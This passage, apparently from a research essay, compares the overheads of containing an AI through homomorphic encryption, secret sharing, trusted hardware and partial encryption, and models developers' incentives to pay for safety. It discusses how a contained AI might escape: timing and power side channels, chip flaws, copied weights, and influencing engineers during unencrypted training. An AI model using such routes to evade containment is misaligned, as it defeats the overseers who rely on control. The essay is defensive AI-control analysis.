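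Other systems give comparable figures. Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt on a single H100, an older Nvidia GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, with 128 encrypted tokens and two public ones. That team started from a different design for the encrypted calculation and wrote a program that automatically works out how to divide it among the GPUs. Neither team timed an unencrypted run, so the table takes all the unencrypted times from Jayashankar and colleagues.

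| Source | GPUs | Encrypted time | Unencrypted time on one GPU | k, by computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 1 B200 | 241 s | 0.02 s | 12,000 |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 8 B200 | 43 s | 0.02 s | 17,200 |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 H100 | 366.4 s | 0.03 s | 12,200 |
| You and colleagues | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | 3,200 |
| You and colleagues | 8 H100 | 25.3 s | 0.03 s | 6,700 |

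These values of k probably underestimate the slowdown in commercial use. A company that serves many customers runs many prompts on each GPU at once, while a single short prompt leaves much of the chip idle, so the unencrypted run takes more GPU time per prompt than it has to. Smaller programs show the same effect. For ResNet-20, a tiny image classifier, Jayashankar and colleagues measured 456 milliseconds with encryption and 2 milliseconds without, a k of only 228. This k is probably low because such a small program hardly uses the GPU, not because encryption is 50 times more efficient for images than for text.

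Writing a reply takes longer than reading a prompt. Yu and colleagues estimate 1.61 minutes for each new token from Llama-3-8B on one A100, a GPU older than the H100. They timed the parts of one layer, which add up to 3.02 seconds, and multiplied by 32 layers rather than timing a full run. At that rate, a reply of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take nearly 11 hours. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds for an unencrypted 128-token prompt on the same type of GPU. Producing one unencrypted token should take less work than processing that prompt, so k is at least about 2,400 here too.

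Some users may accept such delays. Jayashankar and colleagues consider tens of seconds too slow for most interactive services but practical for a hospital that screens genetic data or a law firm that searches a client's files. In these cases confidentiality matters more than speed, and the amount of text is limited.

### Faster software and special chips

Better software has cut k quickly. An encrypted run of BERT-base on one A100 took 602 seconds with THOR, a system described in 2024. Jayashankar and colleagues reduced this to 66 seconds, and You and colleagues to 24.6 seconds. The unencrypted run takes 0.009 seconds, so k fell from about 67,000 to 2,700 in roughly two years on the same type of chip. You and colleagues kept THOR's encrypted calculation and gained their speed by changing how the GPU carried it out.

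Newer general-purpose GPUs, however, have hardly changed k, because each generation sped up encrypted and unencrypted work by similar factors. In tests by Jayashankar and colleagues, k for Llama-3-8B was about 13,900 on the A100, 12,300 on the H100 and 12,000 on the B200. These values are calculated from rounded times, but there is no sign in them that better GPUs alone will close the gap.

Chips designed only for FHE might be faster than GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200 GPUs with several such designs and found that the fastest, a group of eight chips called Cinnamon, would be 4.4 times as fast as the GPUs on average. This is a projection, since the designers only simulated their chips. The simulated chips also cannot run Llama-3-8B, because it needs more memory than they have.

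Intel's Heracles chip is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster at FHE operations than one of the company's Xeon processors. Both chips were running FHE, so these figures don't measure the slowdown relative to unencrypted computation, and a Xeon is a general-purpose processor that runs FHE very slowly. Yu and colleagues took 478 seconds to run one layer of Llama-3-8B with FHE on a Xeon and 3.02 seconds on a GPU, so the GPU was 158 times as fast. If both comparisons had used the same Xeon and task, Heracles would be about 7 to 35 times as fast as that GPU. They did not, so this is only a rough estimate, but a gain of that size would still leave k in the hundreds or thousands.

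### Encrypting the weights and the training

In the systems of Jayashankar, Fan, Yu and their colleagues, a user encrypts a prompt and sends it to a company that holds the model's weights in plaintext. Containment requires encrypting the weights too, because otherwise anyone with access to the machine could copy the model and run it outside containment. The measured values of k therefore understate the slowdown from containment.

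Computation is slower with encrypted weights than with readable ones because of key switching. Multiplying two ciphertexts requires a key switch (You et al.), but multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number does not. When the weights are readable, most of the multiplications in a language model are of this faster type.

Measurements by Fan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much longer it takes to multiply two encrypted numbers than to multiply an encrypted number by a readable one. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, multiplying the encrypted data by the readable weights takes 5.32 seconds for about 28 billion pairs of numbers (some 218 million weights times 128 tokens in the prompt). The attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, also multiplies encrypted numbers by each other. This takes 0.80 seconds for only about 134 million pairs, or about 30 times as long per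 pair. If every multiplication by a weight took that long, a layer would take about 170 seconds instead of 11, and k would rise from 12,000 to nearly 190,000.

This is probably too pessimistic. A computer can add up many encrypted products and do one key switch at the end, and larger matrices allow more of these savings. Memory may be the harder problem. The compression that Jayashankar and colleagues use relies on a pattern in the weights that isn't visible in ciphertext. A ciphertext also has two lists of numbers where an encoded plaintext has one, so their layout would need about 224 terabytes for the encrypted weights of Llama-3-8B. Their largest machines had 2 terabytes of main memory. A different layout could avoid some of the repetition but would require more rotations.

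Encrypted weights would also make it harder to choose the polynomials. Fan and colleagues set the interval for each function by running the unencrypted model on sample text, recording the largest and smallest values and adding a 20% margin. An operator could not do this with a model that must never run unencrypted. The operator would have to use much wider intervals, which need more multiplications, or decrypt some measurements, which would let information out of the box. The problem is worse during training, because the values change as the model learns. If a value left its interval, the results could become meaningless without anyone being able to see why.

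Training is also a far larger job than answering a question, and nearly all of its multiplications would involve two encrypted numbers. Suppose an ordinary training run uses 10,000 GPUs for 30 days. Even at a k of 12,000, the slowdown with readable weights, the encrypted run would take the same GPUs almost 1,000 years. Finishing in 30 days would require 120 million GPUs.

Christiano's original scheme, which runs an existing AI in the box to produce one answer, needs far less computing than contained training. At the speed Yu and colleagues report, a model the size of Llama-3-8B could write 1,000 tokens in about 27 hours on one A100. If encrypting the weights made this 30 times slower, it would take about a month, which almost any company could afford. But a model this size is much too weak to do what Christiano wanted from his AI, and a model with 100 times as many weights would need roughly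 100 times as much computing. The verifier would also have to run under encryption. Still, only contained training looks hopeless on these figures.

### Checking the LessWrong estimate

The LessWrong essay that argues against encrypting the whole development process puts k between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Measurements for encrypted prompts fall in the lower part of this range, and a rough estimate for encrypted weights falls in the middle. The range is reasonable, but too wide to be very informative.

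The essay's example of the overhead is misleading. It says that multiplying two 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds encrypted and nanoseconds unencrypted. That would be a k of several billion, far outside the essay's own range. Such slow multiplication is typical of FHE schemes that encrypt every bit separately. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives a similar figure, about 30 seconds for two 16-bit integers in a scheme called TFHE. These schemes are good at comparisons but poor at arithmetic, so researchers who run language models under encryption use CKKS instead, which multiplies thousands of pairs at once. Processing a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B takes about a trillion multiplications. Done one after another at 9 seconds each, they would take about 290,000 years, but Jayashankar and colleagues processed the prompt with CKKS in 241 seconds on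 one GPU.

The essay also approximates the amount of computation FHE requires as λ⁴ × 2^L, where λ is the security setting and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. Each additional step would therefore double the computation. If this were right, encrypting a large AI would be impossible on any computer, however fast.

Exponential growth of this kind does occur in simple schemes that never refresh their ciphertexts. In the whole-number scheme, each round of multiplying equally noisy results doubles the length of the noise. Noise of 10 bits grows to 80 bits after three rounds and 160 bits after four, so the key would need to double in length for every further round. With bootstrapping, the computer can use a key of the same size throughout, and the total cost is

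total cost = number of operations × cost of one operation, including its share of refreshing

In encryption schemes with bootstrapping, the time each operation takes depends on the security setting, not on the depth of the calculation, so a calculation with twice as many steps takes about twice as long. This has been the standard result since Gentry's work in 2009, and the essay is wrong to apply 2^L to these schemes.

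Measured running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, consistent with the standard result. Fan and colleagues timed one typical layer of Llama-3-8B at 11.12 seconds. At that rate, all 32 layers would take 356 seconds, and the full run took 366.4 seconds. The small difference is expected because a few layers need extra softmax doublings. The polynomials in those 32 layers alone require about 1,290 multiplications in a row. If each one doubled the cost, the cost would grow by a factor with 389 digits.

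The essay suggests that better hardware might reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times after several breakthroughs. The tests by You and colleagues imply a k of 3,200, so reaching 100 would require a further thirtyfold improvement, and reaching 10 a three-hundredfold one. Recent software gains make a k of 100 conceivable for encrypted prompts. A k of 10 is much harder to imagine, because a full-size CKKS ciphertext is hundreds of times larger than the data it holds. A chip that moves data faster would help, but faster memory would speed up ordinary AI too. The essay likewise attributes the larger data and extra operations to the encryption itself, and the measurements support this.

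The essay estimates that training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and argues that even a k of 10 would be too much for a company under competitive pressure. A $100 million training run would cost $1 billion at a k of 10, $300 billion at 3,000 and $1.2 trillion at 12,000. Whether a developer could bear a $1 billion cost depends on its rivals and its reasons for caution, but no company could pay $300 billion or more.

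### From overhead to delay

A developer that cannot pay for k times as much computing today could wait until computing is more plentiful. Suppose the computing available to it grows by a factor g every year. After d years it has gᵈ times as much as at the start, and it can run the encrypted version of today's job once gᵈ = k. Solving for d gives

d = ln k ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 5 and k is 1,000, then d = 6.91 ÷ 1.61, or about 4.3 years. The table uses a fast growth rate, 5, and a slower one, 2.5.

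| Overhead factor k | Where the figure comes from | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best case in the LessWrong essay | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | Less optimistic case in the essay | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | Low end of the essay's present range | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 3,000 | Encrypted prompt, You and colleagues | 5.0 years | 8.7 years |
| 12,000 | Encrypted prompt, Jayashankar and colleagues | 5.8 years | 10.3 years |
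| 1,000,000 | High end of the essay's present range | 8.6 years | 15.1 years |

As k increases, delay grows much more slowly than cost. Increasing k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the cost by a thousand but only doubles the delay. With fivefold annual growth, reducing k from 12,000 to 3,000 cuts the cost by three quarters but the delay by less than a year.

One of the formula's assumptions is that the unencrypted job already uses all of the developer's computing, as a company's largest training run might. If the job uses only 1%, the developer can immediately give it 100 times as much, and the wait depends on k ÷ 100. A k of 1,000 then means a wait of 1.4 years instead of 4.3, and a k of 100 means no wait. Containing a small model or a single answer may therefore be feasible much sooner than containing the training of the largest models.

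The formula also assumes that the work divides well among many machines. Training divides more easily than a single prompt, which You and colleagues ran less than four times as fast on eight GPUs as on one. The formula covers only the wait for enough computing power, so building the encrypted software or repeating a run that fails its test would add time.

Growth in computing, g, depends on chip factories, electricity and investment, and a slowdown would lengthen every delay in the table. Progress in software would shorten the delays by reducing k. If k falls by a factor h every year, the formula becomes d = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln h). With g = 5 and k halving every year, a starting k of 12,000 gives a delay of 4.1 years instead of 5.8. The overhead for BERT-base has recently fallen much faster than that, but mainly because researchers learned to use GPUs more efficiently, and such gains run out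 as the software approaches the limits of the chip.

While g and k stay constant, a developer that encrypts its training stays the same number of years behind a competitor that does not. After 5.8 years, a developer with a k of 12,000 could build an encrypted version of the system it could have built unencrypted at the start. By then, the competitor, if its computing had grown at the same rate, would be training systems with 12,000 times as much computing as the unencrypted version needed.

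## Can the same protection be had more cheaply?

FHE uses mathematics alone to hide an AI from the computer that runs it, but this would put a developer years behind its rivals. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) spreads the work over several computers, each of which holds only a random-looking piece of the data. Trusted hardware runs the AI unencrypted inside a protected area of the processor. A developer could also use FHE for only a small part of the work. All of these add less overhead than encrypting everything, but they either protect less or depend on something that FHE does not need.

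### Splitting a secret among three parties

Terrisse, a LessWrong contributor, proposed MPC for containment in July 2026, in *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. His 2023 plan had relied on a quantum encryption scheme that would make programs at most three times slower, but he later found that an observer could extract information about the encrypted code. MPC itself dates from the 1980s, when two groups of researchers independently showed that several parties can compute any function of data that none of them can read.

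The method hides a secret number as the height of a random line at x = 0. Suppose the secret is 3. The operator picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line 3 + 4x. Alice's share is the height of the line at x = 1, Bob's is the height at x = 2 and Charlie's is the height at x = 3. Two points determine a line, so any two of them could work out the secret together.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, provided the arithmetic wraps around. Here the numbers run from 0 to 12, and 13 counts as 0. Alice's share is 7, which could come from a secret of 0 with a slope of 7, or a secret of 1 with a slope of 6. Each of the 13 possible secrets gives 7 with exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help her find the secret.

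The table adds a second secret, 4, hidden on the line 4 + 6x.

| | Alice (x = 1) | Bob (x = 2) | Charlie (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 3 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Share of 4 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum of own shares | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Product of own shares | 5 | 7 | 5 |

To add the secrets, each party adds its own two shares, without sending any messages. Alice's 7 and 10 make 17, which counts as 4 on this clock. The three sums lie on a new line, 7 + 10x, which starts at the correct answer, 7. If Alice and Bob later want to reveal the answer, they compare their sums. Going from Alice's 4 to Bob's 1 is a fall of 3, which is the same as a rise of 10. One step back from Alice's 4 gives 4 − 10 = −6, which counts as 7.

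Multiplication takes more work. The products in the last row lie on a parabola, because a line times a line has an x² term. The parabola starts at the correct answer, 12, but the parties need all three points to find it, and another multiplication would produce a curve that three points can't fix. The parties therefore return to a line after each multiplication:

1. In advance, they create a random number that none of them knows, each contributing a part of it. They hold shares of it on a parabola and also on a line. Say the number is 5.
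2. Each party adds its parabola share of 5 to its product, and they show one another the results. Together they learn that 12 + 5 = 17, which counts as 4. This tells them nothing about the 12, because nobody knows the 5.
3. Each party subtracts its line share of 5 from 4. The results lie on a line that starts at 4 − 5 = −1, which counts as 12.

Only step 2 requires messages during the calculation, and multiplications that don't depend on one another can share a round of messages. The parties can also add up thousands of products before returning to a line, since a sum of parabolas is still a parabola. Most of the work in a neural network consists of such sums, so hiding the AI's weights should add less overhead to MPC than to FHE.

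For containment, the operator splits the AI's code into shares, and the three parties run a public interpreter on them. They return shares of the result, which only the operator combines. Terrisse's safety argument resembles Christiano's. If Alice's computer behaved differently because the hidden program was dangerous, she could learn something about the program by watching her computer, and the mathematics rules that out. The argument doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve.

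The scheme needs at least three parties, because two can compute XOR with perfect secrecy but not AND, so they can't run every program. Adding parties makes the scheme more robust. Five parties can hide each secret on a random parabola instead of a line, so any two who pool their shares learn nothing.

### What Terrisse's test leaves out

Terrisse tested his scheme on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The game can in principle run any program. A large pattern called Breeder 1 took about one second per step under MPC, and the unprotected version ran three times faster.

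A k of 3 would be far below the thousands that FHE requires. However, three parties who each repeat the calculation already triple the computing, so the test suggests that the rest of the protocol adds almost nothing. That is plausible only because Terrisse kept all the shares on one machine, in separate lists of a Python program, so no messages had to cross a network. Even on one machine, multiplication slowed the protocol considerably. In two simpler tests, each on a row of 256 cells, a rule that uses only XOR ran at about 133,000 steps per second, and one that also uses AND, which is a multiplication, ran at about 4,000.

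In real use the computers would have to be kept apart, because machines close together can leak signals to each other. Terrisse notes that researchers have confirmed such leaks over distances of up to 87.5 metres, and he recommends a separation of at least a kilometre. Light crosses a kilometre in 3.3 microseconds and would take about 0.04 seconds to pass straight through the Earth. If training an AI takes a million steps, each with 1,000 rounds of messages, the travel time adds less than an hour at one kilometre and 16 months with computers on opposite sides of the Earth. Sending the data takes additional time.

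Terrisse also assumed that everyone follows the protocol. A party that sends false shares can corrupt the result, and any two of the three parties can read everything by pooling their shares. The security of MPC therefore depends on the people who run the machines, whereas FHE relies on a mathematical problem that is hard to solve. If one company owned all three machines, a single manager could order staff to combine the shares.

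Physical leaks also remain a risk. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an American encryption machine, which used a provably unbreakable cipher, gave off radio signals that revealed the original message. Terrisse took this history seriously, and in 2023 he guessed that a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw in his earlier design, even if thousands of cryptographers had judged it sound.

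### Language models under MPC

A language model is a harder test than the Game of Life because it uses non-linear functions such as softmax. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* that linear steps on shares add little overhead, while non-linear steps need heavier cryptography.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) measured one of the fastest current systems, which splits each hidden number x into two random-looking parts that add up to x and puts one on each of two servers. To compute a non-linear function, the servers reveal x plus a random mask, and each applies a one-time key to this masked number to get its part of the answer. A third party called a dealer chooses the masks and makes the keys in advance. The servers can't use a mask twice, because two numbers with the same mask would reveal the difference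 between them.

| Model, 128 tokens | Time | Data exchanged | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.07 s | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB |
| BERT-base | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 5.12 s | 3.92 GB | 65.7 GB |

The times exclude making and delivering the keys, as well as realistic network delays. With those delays, Ma and colleagues projected that BERT-base would take 3.36 seconds over a fast local network and 9.94 seconds over a slower, long-distance one. An ordinary run of BERT-base takes about 0.009 seconds on an A100 GPU, so the protected run takes roughly 130 times as long without network delays, 370 times as long on the local network and 1,100 times as long on the slower one. Counting the computing on both servers' GPUs would double the 130-fold figure.

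The fastest FHE run of the same model, by You and colleagues, took 24.6 seconds on an A100. By these figures MPC is about 2.5 to 21 times as fast, partly because it ran on newer GPUs. The advantage shrinks if the user has to wait for the keys. Making them takes about a second and sending all 13.7 gigabytes over the local network takes about 14 more, which brings the total to about 18 seconds. So Terrisse's claim that MPC is several orders of magnitude faster than FHE doesn't hold for this model.

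Published results for larger models favour MPC even less. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted AI, reports that a three-party system called PUMA was the first to run a model with seven billion weights, taking about five minutes per token. Yu and colleagues estimated 1.61 minutes per token for FHE with a slightly larger model. PUMA is an older system, so the difference reflects recent progress in FHE more than the limits of MPC.

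Fast MPC systems also give up part of what attracted Terrisse to the method. With only two servers, they can't achieve perfect secrecy and must rely on unproven assumptions, as FHE does. The dealer knows every mask, so it must not share them with either server. Ma and colleagues also assume that the servers follow the protocol and don't pool their data.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much longer computation takes when the servers are not assumed to be honest. A dishonest operator could, for example, add errors to the shares or reuse an old mask. To guard against this, a small protected module beside each GPU generates the keys locally and checks the results. This protection raised the estimated time for BERT-base from 1.42 to 3.83 seconds, and the tasks considered took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long overall.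 The figures come from a hardware model calibrated on an earlier design.

The protected module also removes the need to send keys, which would otherwise total 256 gigabytes for a single query to the seven-billion-weight LLaMA2-7B. But the module has access to both the masked number and the mask, so it could compute the secret. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their cryptography therefore adds no formal secrecy beyond letting the module do that step directly. This raises the question of whether a chip that the operator already has to trust could do the whole computation.

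### Why one estimate makes MPC a hundred times dearer

*FHE Can't Save Us* treats MPC as an extra overhead of roughly 100 times on top of FHE, while Terrisse, commenting under the essay, recommended MPC because it is faster. The difference is in what they use MPC for. The essay aims to keep any one institution from controlling a powerful AI, so several parties hold pieces of the FHE key and use MPC to run the encrypted computation together. The overheads multiply, and a k of 1,000 becomes 100,000. Terrisse replaces FHE with MPC, whose secret shares already hide the program, so there is no slow encrypted arithmetic for MPC to make slower.

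The overhead looks higher than even the essay's purpose requires. Computing on ciphertexts takes no secret key, so the parties could leave that work to any machine. They would need MPC only to create the shared key and decrypt the verdict, which take very little computation compared with training an AI. Cryptographers commonly combine FHE and MPC, and *On Ashton Kutcher and Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2023), a cryptographer's blog post, describes FHE as an ingredient of MPC.

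The essay's formulas are consistent with this. For protocols that use secret sharing, they give an overhead of between n² and n³ times the size of the original calculation, where n is the number of parties. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of 9 to 27 for three parties and 100 to 1,000 for ten. A factor of 100 is therefore reasonable for a large group running an ordinary program under MPC, but it is a poor guide to the overhead the group would add to a program that already runs under FHE.

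### Letting the AI run inside a trusted chip

Cloud companies use trusted hardware to run customers' programs on machines whose contents the companies' own staff can't read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the version now available for AI, which combines an Intel processor with Nvidia GPUs:

1. The processor starts the program in a sealed area and encrypts its memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives.
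2. The hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check this record, a step called attestation, and the GPU releases its own keys only if the check succeeds.
3. Data travel in encrypted form between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another.
4. Inside the chip, the data are in plaintext and the calculation runs at nearly full speed.

The arithmetic is ordinary, so almost all the overhead comes from moving data and instructions between chips. The table shows how much less text each system processed per second in confidential mode, and the corresponding k. The training row shows the reduction in training speed instead.

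| Source | Hardware and task | Loss of speed | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, answering | 4–8% | 1.04–1.09 |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | H100, answering, Mistral-7B | 17.7% | 1.22 |
| The same benchmark | H100, answering, Qwen3-30B | 21.1% | 1.27 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, standard software | 34–39% | 1.5–1.6 |
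| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, tuned software | 1–3% | 1.01–1.03 |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | 1.11–1.15 |

The results differ mainly because of software. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One program sent about 185 instructions for each step of its reply, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. In a test program, bundling all the instructions together cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Training costs more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data, and tuning can't remove that overhead. Even so, a $100 million training run would cost at most about $115 million, compared with $1.2 trillion under FHE at a k of 12,000. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the hardware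 was secure.

Trusted hardware is a poor fit for containment because it protects a program from the machine's owner, whereas containment has to protect everyone else from the program. The AI runs decrypted inside the chip, so its choices can affect how long a calculation takes or how much power the chip draws. An observer might be able to tell one program from another from these differences, and Christiano's proof depends on that being impossible. Nvidia's confidential mode switches off precise timers and some monitoring tools to prevent this kind of leak.

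Attestation can show an outside inspector that a machine loaded only approved software, including a gatekeeper program that blocks every output until a verifier approves it. But the gatekeeper would read the AI's output in plaintext, a risk that Christiano avoided by running his verifier under encryption.

The operator must also trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a flaw in its design. Xue and colleagues leave physical attacks on their modules out of their security analysis. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a forum post in favour of trusted hardware, concedes that it gives attackers many more points of attack than standard encryption does. The post adds, correctly, that cryptography also depends on unproven assumptions and on software without mistakes. But most of the flaws that could let a program escape from a chip would not help it escape from FHE.

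A commenter on the online post *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption* doubted that attacks through timing or power use by a very sophisticated AI were an important part of the problem. The commenter expected widely used AI systems to cause serious trouble well before a tightly confined one could, and thought even a tenfold overhead was probably too much. On that view, ordinary isolation and trusted hardware would provide most of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the overhead. They offer much less protection against an AI that is better at finding flaws than its designers, the case Christiano had in mind.

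### Encrypting only part of the work

A developer could also apply FHE to a small share of the computing. Let f be that share. The rest, 1 − f, costs what it did before, and the encrypted share costs k times as much:

total cost = (1 − f) + fk = 1 + f(k − 1)

where 1 is the cost of the whole job without encryption. The table uses a k of 1,000 and the 12,000 measured for encrypted prompts.

| Share of the computing under encryption (f) | Total cost at k = 1,000 | Total cost at k = 12,000 |
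|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 13 |
| 1% | 11 | 121 |
| 10% | 101 | 1,201 |

If k is 1,000, encrypting a thousandth of the work doubles the total cost, and encrypting a hundredth makes it about 11 times as high. To keep the tax at 10%, the developer could encrypt only one ten-thousandth of the work. But in a large project, even a small share can be a lot of computing. Training on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 7.2 million GPU-hours, and a thousandth of that is work that would take 7,200 GPU-hours without encryption. The developer could use that share for encrypted runs of the finished model.

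Which part is encrypted matters as much as its size. Some systems protect only certain steps of each run. *CipherGenome* (2026), which applies a model to genetic data, encrypts the work that a user's computer sends to a server holding 29 gigabytes of the model's weights. Processing 1,024 tokens takes 5.03 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds without protection, so k is only 3.8. *SpliTEE* (2026) divides each run between a protected processor and an ordinary GPU, because running everything on the protected processor took 14 times as long as using the GPU alone. Such designs can keep a user's data private, but they wouldn't contain an AI, because containment requires encrypting every run from start to finish.

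If only some runs are encrypted, the natural choice is those in which a finished AI answers a question and the verifier checks the answer. That leaves training unencrypted, so the AI may become dangerous while it can still affect the computers around it. Anyone with access to those computers can copy its weights, and one forgotten copy would make the later encryption pointless. Engineers also read the model's outputs during training, so it could influence them before it is encrypted.

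The risk of leaving training unencrypted depends on the kind of training. A model that learns by using software tools has many more ways to act on the world than one that only predicts the next word of existing texts. A developer could encrypt only the tool-using stage, but that works only if the stage is a small share of the total. A developer could also train on trusted hardware and use FHE for the final runs. With a k of 1.15 for training on trusted hardware and 1,000 for the last thousandth of the work under FHE, the total would be about 2.15 times the original cost. *FHE Can't Save Us* ends by suggesting that cryptography might offer comparable guarantees without encrypting all of training, but it doesn't propose a method.

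### The options side by side

The overhead figures for FHE and MPC come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

| Option | Overhead factor k | What the operator has to assume | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE for all the work | About 3,000 to 17,000, and more with hidden weights | Certain mathematical problems are hard, and the key stays out of reach | Nobody without the key can detect any effect of the AI through the computation |
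| MPC in place of FHE | 3 in a toy test, and about 130 to 1,100 for BERT-base by elapsed time | Too few parties pool their shares to reveal the secret, and all follow the protocol | No single party learns anything about the AI, with perfect secrecy only if there are at least three parties |
| Trusted hardware | About 1.01 to 1.6 | The chip has no exploitable flaw, and its maker is trustworthy | The machine's owner can't read the data, and outsiders can check which software it loaded, but the AI itself runs decrypted |
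| FHE for a share f of the work | 1 + f(k − 1), or about 2 for f = 0.1% and k = 1,000 | The same as for full FHE, and the AI does no harm before encryption begins | The same as for full FHE, but only during the encrypted runs |

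## When does it pay a developer to bear a safety cost?

Trusted hardware adds anywhere from 1% to 60% to the cost of running an AI, while full encryption multiplies it by thousands. A developer that cares only about its own finances would accept a safety measure if it gained more from the measure than it lost. As a formula, the developer adopts the measure if

rL + G > C + qV

The left side is the benefit to the developer:

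- r is the amount by which the measure cuts the risk of an accident.
- L is what the accident would cost the developer itself.
- G is any gain in trust or compliance, such as customers who pay more for a safer product or a fine that the developer avoids.

The right side is the cost:

- C is the direct cost, which includes computing, staff and income that arrives late.
- q is the probability that a rival overtakes the developer because of the measure.
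- V is the prize that the developer would then lose, such as the profits of leading the market.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An accident would cost the developer $30 billion, and the measure cuts the probability of an accident by 5 percentage points, so it is worth 0.05 × $30 billion = $1.5 billion. Leading the market is worth $20 billion, and G is zero.

| Measure | Benefit | Direct cost | Expected loss from being overtaken | Decision |
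|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay, 2% chance of being overtaken | $1.5bn | $0.2bn | $0.4bn | Accept |
| One-year delay, 70% chance of being overtaken | $1.5bn | $0.2bn | $14bn | Refuse |
| One-year delay that also binds every rival | $1.5bn | $0.2bn | 0 | Accept |
| Tenfold cost on a $1bn training run, also binding every rival | $1.5bn | $9bn | 0 | Refuse |

With a direct cost of $0.2 billion, the developer can accept up to a 6.5% chance of being overtaken. A rule that binds every rival removes that risk, so the year's delay becomes acceptable, but it doesn't reduce the direct cost. Even with no rivals, this developer would pay at most $1.5 billion extra for a $1 billion run, which is an overhead factor k of 2.5.

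Direct cost and competitive loss therefore need different remedies. Cheaper cryptography reduces the direct cost, while agreements, laws and a long lead over rivals reduce the competitive loss.

### Why a company counts only part of the harm

L is the developer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the total harm to society. If the accident did $300 billion of damage to society, cutting its probability by 5 points would be worth $15 billion, more than the $9 billion the measure costs. The company refuses the measure because $270 billion of the damage would fall on other people.

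Companies do have some reasons to count harm to others. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe three sources of pressure in ordinary industries: customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that award damages, and regulators. They expected each to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may not understand it much better. Many of the people an AI could harm are not its customers, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers.

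A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so one worth $30 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $3 trillion accident than a $30 billion one. Askell and her colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes, which are the ones that containment aims to prevent.

They also caution that the prize for being first may be small. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this advantage often outweighs the benefits of going first. If that holds for AI, V is low and a developer loses little by delaying. Their argument about racing applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

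### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of how competition erodes safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
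4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

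s = μ ÷ (en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because a large μ means that skill matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases. The last three columns give the probability of disaster.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
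|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

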